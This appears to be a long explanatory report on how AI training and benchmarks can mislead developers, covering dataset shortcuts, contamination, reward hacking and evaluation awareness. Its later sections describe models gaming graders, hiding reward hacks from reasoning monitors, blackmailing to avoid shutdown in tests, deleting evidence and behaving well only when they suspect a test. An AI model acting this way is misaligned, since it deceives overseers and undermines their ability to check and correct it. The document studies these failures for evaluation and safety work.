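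Anthropic acknowledges the possibility and mentions another indirect influence. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models did have incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Unintended incentives in a training run that ended years ago could therefore still affect a developer's new model.

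Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how a model's reasoning changes when training rewards only the final answer. Their main results come from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of reasoning task. They cut off its reasoning at successive points, made it answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer at each point with the probability after the full reasoning. If cutting the reasoning makes no difference, the model had in effect settled on its answer before reasoning.

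By this measure, the reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks during training. By the end, it mattered very little on 18 tasks. The researchers also gave the reasoning, with the answer removed, to another model and checked whether that model's answer changed when it could also see the question. On 17 tasks, the reasoning became less sufficient without the question. On some matrix puzzles, for instance, accuracy rose as the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

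On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reasoning seems to have been unnecessary, and the model wasn't necessarily hiding anything. But a developer who saw accuracy rise alongside pages of reasoning would naturally assume the model was getting better at reasoning. Yu and colleagues reversed the decline, with no loss of accuracy, by adding rewards for both qualities. This fix requires developers to grade the reasoning deliberately, if only for whether the model uses it and whether it is complete.

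OpenAI found a different change in o3. The finished model occasionally wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces this to training meant to improve general abilities, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tasks. The model also reasoned more about what a grader or monitor might check. In one test it concluded from its instructions that "they can't check. So we can lie". OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking during this period, so the model was apparently thinking more about grading without exploiting it much more.

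*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, Columbia University, 2026) found that a model's written reasoning can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models on identical tasks, one with a correct reward and the other with a faulty one, and did not grade the reasoning of either. In one task, the prompt asked for an answer within a word limit, and the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to write a program, and the faulty reward went to programs that passed some tests but failed others.

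On average, models trained with faulty rewards did the wrong thing 87 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for models trained with correct rewards. Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the instructions and the reasoning but flagged only 18 percent of the bad cases. In the word-limit task, a model could plan carefully to stay within the limit and then write three times too much. Anyone who counted the words would have noticed at once, but a developer who relied on the reasoning would have found the intended goal in it and concluded that the training was working. The rewards in these experiments contradicted the prompts much more directly than most accidental flaws would.

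Yan and Hewitt then tried to work out from the training records what the training actually rewarded. They showed a language model outputs that had earned different rewards and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. They tested each guess by adding it to an untrained model's prompt, and kept the one that raised the model's reward. When they trained new models with that description in the prompt, the models' reasoning became easier to monitor, by 24 or 42 percentage points depending on the measure. One of these models now began a programming task by writing "We need to produce buggy solution".

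## Why benchmarks built or cleaned to resist shortcuts still contain them

People other than a model's developers usually write the tests, and many of them take great care to prevent shortcuts. A careful designer lists the ways a system could score well without doing the task, then removes each one. This shows that the listed shortcuts are gone, but it is weak evidence that there are no others. Any that remain are ones the designer didn't think of, so the same person will probably miss them again on a second look.

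A second reviewer can find shortcuts the first missed, and comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many both missed. If one reviewer finds 12 shortcuts and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists, the second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's shortcuts. If that reviewer also found two-thirds of all the shortcuts, there are 15 in total, and the two reviewers have found 14. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. But the method assumes that every shortcut is equally easy to notice. Reviewers with similar training tend to notice the same things, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate comes out too low.

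### Answering without reading half the question

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how the two sentences are related. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false (neutral). A model should not be able to choose the right label without the premise.

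The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, SNLI, has about 550,000 such pairs. Its designers showed photo captions to online workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. This kept the labels balanced, so a model that always gives the most common label scores only 34.3 percent. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the correct label 67 percent of the time.

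The workers had found quick ways to write their sentences. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "never", or wrote that somebody was asleep. For neutral sentences they added a reason or purpose, which made the sentences longer. For entailments they replaced specific words with general ones. The designers may have encouraged this, because the example of the two dogs comes from their instructions to the workers, where the sample answers include "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

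Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. On six of them, it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. The table shows five of the ten.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them from photo captions | 34.3% | 69.0% |
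| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them from varied texts | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SPR, the network beat the best published result of 80.6 percent without seeing any premises. On DPR it did no better than guessing, although Poliak and colleagues had expected DPR's construction to especially favour a model that sees only the hypothesis. Even researchers looking for this shortcut could not tell which datasets had it until they ran the test.

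Gururangan and colleagues then checked how much leading models relied on these cues. They divided SNLI's test items into those their classifier got right without the premise and those it got wrong. The best of three models scored 86.5 percent overall, 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. It can't have relied on the cues alone, because they point to the wrong answer throughout the second group, but its overall score made it look better at inference than it was.

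*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in datasets whose hypotheses were written by language models instead of people. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share writing habits. Researchers were still using SNLI in 2026, when *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* listed "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of a contradiction.

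### Adversarial filtering

Gururangan and colleagues warned that cleaning a benchmark by deleting the items a classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone can create new cues. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the word "no", 80 of them are contradictions, and the classifier labels all 100 as contradictions. Deleting the 80 it gets right leaves 20 hypotheses with "no", none of which is a contradiction, so a model can now use the word to rule out contradiction.

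Adversarial filtering replaces easy wrong answers instead of deleting items. *HypoNLI* (2020) mentions it as a way to remove hypothesis-only cues, at the price of slower and more expensive data collection. Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 with a benchmark called SWAG, in which a model reads about a scene and picks what happens next from four endings. One ending is real and comes from a video caption. The procedure for choosing the other three is roughly this:

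1. A language model writes a large pool of false endings for each scene.
2. The designers attach a few of them to the scene as wrong options.
3. They split the scenes at random into two parts and train a classifier on one part to tell real endings from false ones.
4. They run the classifier on the other part. Where it easily rejects a false ending, they swap in one from the pool that it finds more convincing.
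5. They split the scenes again and repeat until the classifier does little better than guessing.

SWAG's designers used several fairly simple classifiers based on features such as word choice and parts of speech. Human workers then checked the results. The best models of the time scored below 60 percent, while people scored 88 percent. Within months, Google's new language model BERT scored about 86 percent.

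Zellers and colleagues reported in *HellaSwag* (2019) that BERT could choose the right ending about 75 percent of the time without seeing the scene, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The false endings still differed from human writing in ways that the simple classifiers could not detect. A filter of this kind can only remove cues that its own classifier can use, so a more capable model may find others.

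"HellaSwag" introduced a replacement benchmark of the same name, using BERT as the classifier and a better language model to write the endings. BERT's score dropped below 48 percent, while people scored above 95 percent. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 95 percent. That may show an improvement in common sense, but the score alone can't rule out that GPT-4 used cues BERT had missed.

Filtering against one model can also exaggerate later progress. shash42 imagines a designer who keeps only the 30 percent of items that a leading model gets wrong. That model scores zero when the benchmark comes out, but a different model of the same ability would score 70 percent if its errors were independent. Real models share many errors, as the ImageNet comparisons showed, so the jump would be smaller but would still look like progress.

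A more recent example is MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images. Its designers removed questions that language models could answer from the text alone, but shash42 reports that at least half of the remaining questions can still be answered without the image.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to design a test that nobody could prepare for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that high skill is poor evidence of a system's intelligence. Developers can build in knowledge of a task, in which case the skill is largely a product of their own intelligence, or they can give the system enormous amounts of practice. With no limit on either, they could make it very good at any number of tasks and still leave it unable to cope with a new one. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge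 and experience it started with and the difficulty of the tasks.

Each puzzle in Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help, and the examples are too few for ordinary machine learning. Solvers need no language or general knowledge, only ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist. Official scores come from 100 private puzzles.

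The first public contest, in 2020, attracted over 900 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by brute-force search, while no entry based on deep learning got above 1 percent. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the developers of the top two entries each wrote a fixed set of grid operations. The program searched for a sequence of these operations that reproduced the example pairs, then applied it to the new grid. The runner-up had 50 operations, which gives 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible four-step sequences, few enough for a computer to search.

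Chollet and the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest launched in 2024, later reviewed these results. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the 2020 entries combined could solve 49 percent of the private puzzles, and that the best single entry of this kind eventually reached 40 percent. These programs worked out each puzzle from its examples and had memorised no answers, but people had chosen the operations, and much of the insight was in that choice. The 2020 winner wrote, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

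Later teams relied more on training. The 2024 winners, the ARChitects, scored 53.5 percent with a language model they briefly retrained on the examples in each test puzzle. Entries like theirs first had to be trained on a large supply of similar puzzles, and researchers had released a collection of 400,000. Each private puzzle still had its own rule, but training on so many puzzles may have covered something close to most of the rules a designer is likely to invent.

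ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complex, partly to resist brute-force search. The average puzzle took people about 300 seconds, up from 30. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24 percent, again with the help of artificial puzzles.

### A model that knew the colours

The organisers also tested commercial models, including Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their software presents the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its written reasoning, the model nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

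Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, concluded that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. They believe that leading models now overfit to both versions of the test, "accidentally or intentionally", but could not tell which, or how much this had raised the scores. The colours are stronger evidence that the model had seen ARC material than that it had overfit to the test. People use the same colours when they display and discuss the public puzzles, so a model could learn them from web pages without getting better at solving the puzzles.

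*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how the overfitting could happen even though the private puzzles stayed secret. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same type, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Because the private puzzles resembled the public ones, a model that had practised on enough imitations would have little new to work out.

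### Games without instructions

The foundation changed the format for ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026. The player faces a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The scoring penalises trying everything, because the score for each level is the human player's number of actions divided by the model's, squared. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets (10/100)², or 1 percent.

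The designers also guarded against several known shortcuts. They aimed to reject levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate programs. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones deliberately differ from them.

The foundation's main leaderboard originally excluded harnesses, the software around a model that manages things like its memory and tools, to keep out skill that developers build in. In an early trial, researchers built harnesses for three games, and the foundation then tried them on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one of these other games but left it at 0 on another. The foundation took this as evidence that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, although this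 harness seems to have carried over to one of them.

The best model scored 0.5 percent at launch, and some of that failure came from the test set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of GPT-5.6's low score to two general settings that the official test left off. One lets the model keep its reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condenses a long history so the model can still use it. The foundation had meant to exclude the developers' knowledge of the games, but its set-up also removed some of the model's memory.

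That month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported a far higher score on the public games. They ran one model, then ran a second on the games where the first scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. Their method may well work, but rerunning only the low-scoring games lets luck raise the total, and the foundation doesn't treat results on public games as evidence of progress.

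The organisers now publish scores for two set-ups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while a provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the first near-perfect result on private games, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores for December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
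|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score in December, at 81.2 percent.

These results are better evidence of general ability than similar scores on the older puzzles would be, because the private games are unlike the public ones and the adapters contain no strategy for playing them. But the results don't show whether a developer trained its model on thousands of invented games in the same style. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants to discount it, but it can't inspect the companies' training data.

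In the 2026 contest, four teams scored above 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, compared with 24 percent for the winner a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes another leading entry's performance to many design and training choices, with no single decisive component. Chollet's distinction is hard to apply to such a system because both the people and the model contributed to solving the puzzles. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that should require new ideas.

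### Removing test questions by matching text

A benchmark with perfect questions can still be contaminated. Developers try to prevent this by decontamination, which usually means searching the training text for passages that match test items and deleting them. Brown, Mann and colleagues describe an early large-scale attempt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test and the training text. A bug made the filter miss some overlaps, and by the time they found it, retraining the model would have cost too much.

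A filter like this can fail even when it works as intended. A 25-word question contains 13 runs of 13 consecutive words, and the thirteenth word is in all of them, so changing that one word is enough to make the filter miss the question. Matching shorter runs would catch more altered copies but would also delete more unrelated text, because short phrases often recur by chance.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They used a language model to reword or translate test questions without changing their meaning, and the altered questions got past the usual matching filters. A fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on altered questions scored about as well as GPT-4 on benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, although it was far less capable than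 GPT-4 overall.

The researchers contaminated the model on purpose, so the experiment shows how large the effect can be, not how large it usually is. They also built a stronger filter, which finds the training passages closest in meaning to each test item and asks a language model whether any is a rewording. In two widely used collections of training text, they found overlaps with between 8 and 18 percent of HumanEval's programming problems. They also found reworded test items in training data written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so contamination can spread through text from other models.

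Designers sometimes add a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find copies of the test, but someone who rewords a question on a web page is unlikely to copy the marker. Developers can also look for signs of exposure by comparing scores on old and new questions, which doesn't require finding copies. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes researchers who wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K and found that some models scored as much as 10 percent higher on the originals. The gap suggests that those models had seen the originals or close copies, though small differences in difficulty could also contribute.

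### What would a model trained to 90 percent still be unable to do?

shash42 thinks that designers could foresee many of these failures. Before releasing a benchmark, they should imagine training a model on similar items until it scores 90 percent, then ask what it would still be unable to do. PostTrainBench, for example, gives an AI agent ten hours and one processor to improve a small language model, and people take it as a measure of progress towards AI that improves itself. The easiest way to score well is to find a recent, stronger model and train the small one on its outputs. The two best agents do this in most of their runs. An agent that has mastered this could not improve the strongest model in existence, because there would be no better one to copy.

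shash42 argues that a shortcut matters even if current models don't use it, because developers will optimise for any benchmark that becomes popular and eventually find the easiest route to a high score. The designer therefore needs to look for that route before anyone has a reason to use it. shash42 recommends training small models on similar data, reading their outputs, and asking a coding agent to look for exploits, which can reveal shortcuts the designer would never have thought of.

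SNLI supports this argument. Gururangan and colleagues got similar results with logistic regression, a method much older than the dataset, so its designers could have found the cues before they released it. SWAG is a harder case, because its designers trained classifiers to detect cues, and the model that found the remaining ones did not yet exist. Chollet had warned in 2019 that unlimited practice could produce skill without intelligence, but the second version of ARC-AGI kept a format that developers could practise on. And shash42 accepts that nobody can find every shortcut with limited time and resources.

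## Why training against a shortcut can leave it in place

Because nobody can foresee every shortcut, developers often have to wait until a system uses one and then train it to stop. They penalise the shortcut, or add training examples in which it doesn't work, until they no longer see it. By then the system may have stopped using the shortcut, switched to another, or kept using it without showing the sign that revealed it.

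The team with the coding assistant could be in any of these positions once its detector stops flagging anything, and the team would have to measure something other than stored answers to find out which.

### One shortcut in place of another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made a set of pictures with two deliberate shortcuts. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The model has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background matched the car's type 95 percent of the time, so most sedans appeared in places like alleys and most trucks in places like forest roads. The other object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched 95 percent of the time. A model could therefore do well on the training pictures without using the car itself.

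An ordinary image model got 97.6 percent right on pictures with the same mix of cues as its training data. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points when only the object was, and by 69.2 points when both were. The model had learned both shortcuts, and each partly made up for the loss of the other.

Li and colleagues then tried four methods of training a model not to use a shortcut that developers know about. For these methods, each training picture needs a label for its type of background or object. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on misleading pictures with a method called DI.

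| Cues the developers labelled | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Object | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Both | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

When the developers labelled only the background, the model stopped relying on it and relied more than twice as much on the object. All four methods had this effect to some degree, whichever cue the developers labelled. This makes sense, because the unlabelled cue still gave the right answer 95 percent of the time in training.

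The model did improve overall, since pictures in which both cues were misleading now lowered its score by 25 points instead of 69. Developers who had thought only of backgrounds would be right that their guard had helped. But because misleading backgrounds no longer hurt the model's score, they could easily conclude that it was now using the car itself.

Labelling both cues almost removed the problem, but accuracy on pictures with the usual mix of cues fell from 97.6 to 89.0 percent. Shortcuts nearly always give the right answer on such pictures, so a team choosing between models by this score would have kept the one that used shortcuts.

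Some methods try to identify the shortcut without labels. One of them, EIIL, briefly trains a reference model and treats whatever that model has learned as the shortcut to remove. After one pass through the data, the reference model had mostly learned backgrounds. EIIL then cut the loss from misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points, but the loss from misleading objects rose to 24.7. With a reference model trained for two passes, the losses were 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects. An engineer's choice of the number of passes would therefore have determined which shortcut survived, probably without the engineer knowing it.

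Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a dataset that researchers had used for more than a decade. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. When the team added a watermark to every test picture, the accuracy of one standard model fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent.

Their evidence that guards strengthen other shortcuts is weaker on ImageNet. Adding a watermark raised a model's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After altered textures in the training pictures had made the model rely less on texture, the watermark raised it by 36. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of each kind of object, so the 6-point difference comes from three pictures. Many of the other increases on ImageNet were under 10 percent.

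Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduced the model's reliance on several shortcuts at once. It trains a separate final layer of the network on each kind of altered picture. Another layer estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and gives more weight to the matching final layer. On the car pictures, the model's ordinary accuracy was 96.7 percent, and no combination of misleading cues lowered it by more than 5.9 percentage points. But the designers have to know which kinds of shortcut to include. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that nobody can remove shortcuts without making some assumption about them.

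*FORT-Searcher* (2026) applies a similar idea to tasks for training search agents, models that look for an answer through a series of searches. It lists four ways to cut a search short:

- A single clue may narrow the answer down to one or a few candidates.
- One page may confirm several clues at once.
- The question may contain a name or number that lets the agent skip a step.
- The model may already know the answer.

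These four overlap. For example, an exact quotation can be both a very specific clue and a way to skip a step. The task designers therefore try to control all four together.

### Gender bias that survived its removal

Before modern language models, many programs represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding. Words used in similar ways had similar lists. These lists picked up stereotypes from the text used to create them. One widely used set completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

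In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a measure of this bias and a way to remove it. They found a direction, g, that separates words like "he" from words like "she", and measured the bias of a word w by how far it lay along that direction, w · g. For every word that is not inherently about gender, they then subtracted that part:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

If g has length 1, the bias of the new word is w · g − (w · g) × 1, which is zero. So any word would get a perfect score after this treatment, whatever information remained in its numbers. By Mayo's standard, measuring the bias again in the same way is not a test, because the result couldn't have been bad.

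Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the bias in each word's neighbours instead. After the treatment, "nurse" was no longer closer to female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction changes little else about a word, so most words keep their old neighbours.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words by the original measure and had a program sort them into two groups using only the treated lists. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before treatment and about 50 percent expected from random sorting.

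They also tested a method that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, which gathers most of the gender information into one number during training so that users can drop that number. With this method, the match fell from 100 percent to 85.6 percent. In another experiment, a classifier learned from 1,000 biased words and predicted the bias of 4,000 others. It was right 89 percent of the time with Bolukbasi's method and 97 percent with Zhao's, compared with 98 to 99 percent for the untreated words.

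These experiments used the most biased words, where traces of bias should be easiest to find, so they don't show how much bias an ordinary word kept. They also don't measure harm to anyone, though Gonen and Goldberg argue that a program for sorting job applications could still learn to favour men from stereotyped words, even if none of those words was closer to "he" than to "she".

Bolukbasi and colleagues had openly mentioned "indirect bias" in a longer version of their article, but they did not measure how much of it remained. They had used the same formula to define the bias, remove it and check that it was gone, so the check gave them no reason to look further.

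### A model that mentioned its hacks less often

Similarly, if a penalty applies to a model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning that it is exploiting the grading.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which this happened through an accident like the ones at Anthropic and OpenAI. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

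Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26 percent, as the signs of hacking in the solutions did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the model mentions | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks that it does not mention | 112 | 459 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |

A developer who counted words about hacking would have seen a 61 percent fall and thought the penalty was working well, even though the number of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have roughly quadrupled. Reading the reasoning would still have been of some use, because most hacks were mentioned there.

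Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and there the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased, since hacking can also increase during training when nobody grades the reasoning.

Dragan and Popa (2026) give this run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had earlier warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that such penalties can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

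Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep a model easy to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Models with better pretraining can also do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

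According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Safety training and a model that recognised tests

Developers also train models to behave well, and they have the same difficulty judging the result. If a model used to blackmail people in tests and has stopped, it may have become better behaved in general. But it may still misbehave in other situations, or behave well only when something suggests it is being tested.

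Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how the company tried to tell these possibilities apart. In the main test, other Claude models acted out variations on about 400 scenarios and graded the model's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4, previously the best. A second set of tests gave the model opportunities to commit serious misconduct at fictional companies, such as blackmailing an executive to avoid a shutdown. Earlier Claude models often committed such misconduct, whereas Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 attempts.

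However, Sonnet 4.5 said that it suspected a test, or refused on those grounds, in about 13 percent of the main test's transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute found unprompted remarks of this kind in 16.6 percent of its scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, counted clear references to testing in 58 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 never used strategic deception in Apollo's tests, but in at least some cases it was more honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo couldn't rule out that this partly explained the lack of deception.

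When the institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test or real use, the model did about as well as earlier models. So it may have been more likely to mention tests without being better at recognising them. Anthropic points out that earlier models might also have recognised tests and adjusted their behaviour without saying so, in which case their results would be in doubt too.

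Anthropic then had another model reject test messages that looked unrealistic. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25 percent and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5 percent. The increase was small, but we would expect an increase if suspecting a test made the model behave better.

The company also compared the internal activity of the final model with that of a version from near the start of the later stages of training. It used a method that breaks this activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of content. On the test scenarios, several features for fake, fictional or machine-generated material were among those that had strengthened most.

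Anthropic next suppressed this internal activity to see whether the model's behaviour depended on it. The researchers chose 14 patterns that seemed related to recognising a test. Some were features like those above, and others were differences in activity between pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one. They pushed the model's activity away from one pattern at a time while the model responded to 100 scenarios.

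Without this intervention, the model mentioned the test more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the patterns made it mention the test less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. When the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength, the model never misbehaved, so disturbing the network was not enough by itself to cause the misbehavior.

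In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays a company assistant that has given confidential techniques to students and can delete the evidence without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete the files. After the researchers suppressed a pattern related to testing, it did its routine work and then deleted them. Its normal response had not mentioned a test, which suggests that evaluation awareness could influence the model without appearing in its text.

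Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It noted that the model was not necessarily being deceptive, because a suspicious scenario might simply remind it of its ethical principles. Either way, the scores can overstate how well the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

### Why Anthropic still judged the model improved

Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that Sonnet 4.5 was nevertheless better than earlier models. The model behaved similarly in late training, in tests, and in trial use inside and outside the company. An automated monitor checked about a tenth of the model's actions in ordinary programming work at Anthropic and found no increase in concerning behaviour. Many test scenarios were also less obviously artificial and consistently failed to make the model suspicious.

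The suppression experiment provided further evidence, because the final Sonnet 4.5 model never misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4, even with a pattern suppressed. This comparison is not very persuasive on the 100 scenarios above. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of them and Sonnet 4.5 under suppression in 8 or 9 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In tests of whether the model would sabotage research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40 percent of the time, while suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to only a few percent. In tests involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero.

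The comparison may also be unfair to either model. Sonnet 4.5 may have kept some ability to recognise tests despite the suppression, which would make it look better than it was. Sonnet 4 kept whatever awareness it had and might have done worse without it. Anthropic acknowledges that suppression could also have interfered directly with Sonnet 4.5's ethical judgement.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Since the final version held up better, Anthropic concluded that training had also improved the model in ways that didn't depend on evaluation awareness. That conclusion seems reasonable. But ordinary trial use rarely gives a model an opportunity for blackmail or large-scale fraud, so it provides little evidence about those situations. Anthropic called for more realistic tests.

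OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a similar result in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's models to apply explicit rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. In scenarios chosen to differ from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

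Developers did not have a good way to work out which parts of training had made which traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring this. If it works well in practice, developers could use it to check whether they were rewarding good behaviour or a model's ability to recognise tests.

### Teaching examples and teaching reasons

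Anthropic did not fully explain Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness in the system card, saying only that it expected a connection with broader safety training, which now covered behaviour similar to some of the tests. Eight months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) described this training more fully. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only released Claude models that Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas closely resembling its blackmail and sabotage tests.

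The two deceptive actions in 52,000 attempts therefore came from tests that the model had in effect been trained for, and the training worked on that task. But Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike its training. This does not contradict the system card's conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 had improved on earlier models.

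Kutasov and colleagues found that the original misbehaviour came from a gap in safety training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests required the model to act on its own using software tools. In that unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to revert to what it had learned in pretraining, treating the scenario as a dramatic story and acting like an AI in fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved even more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

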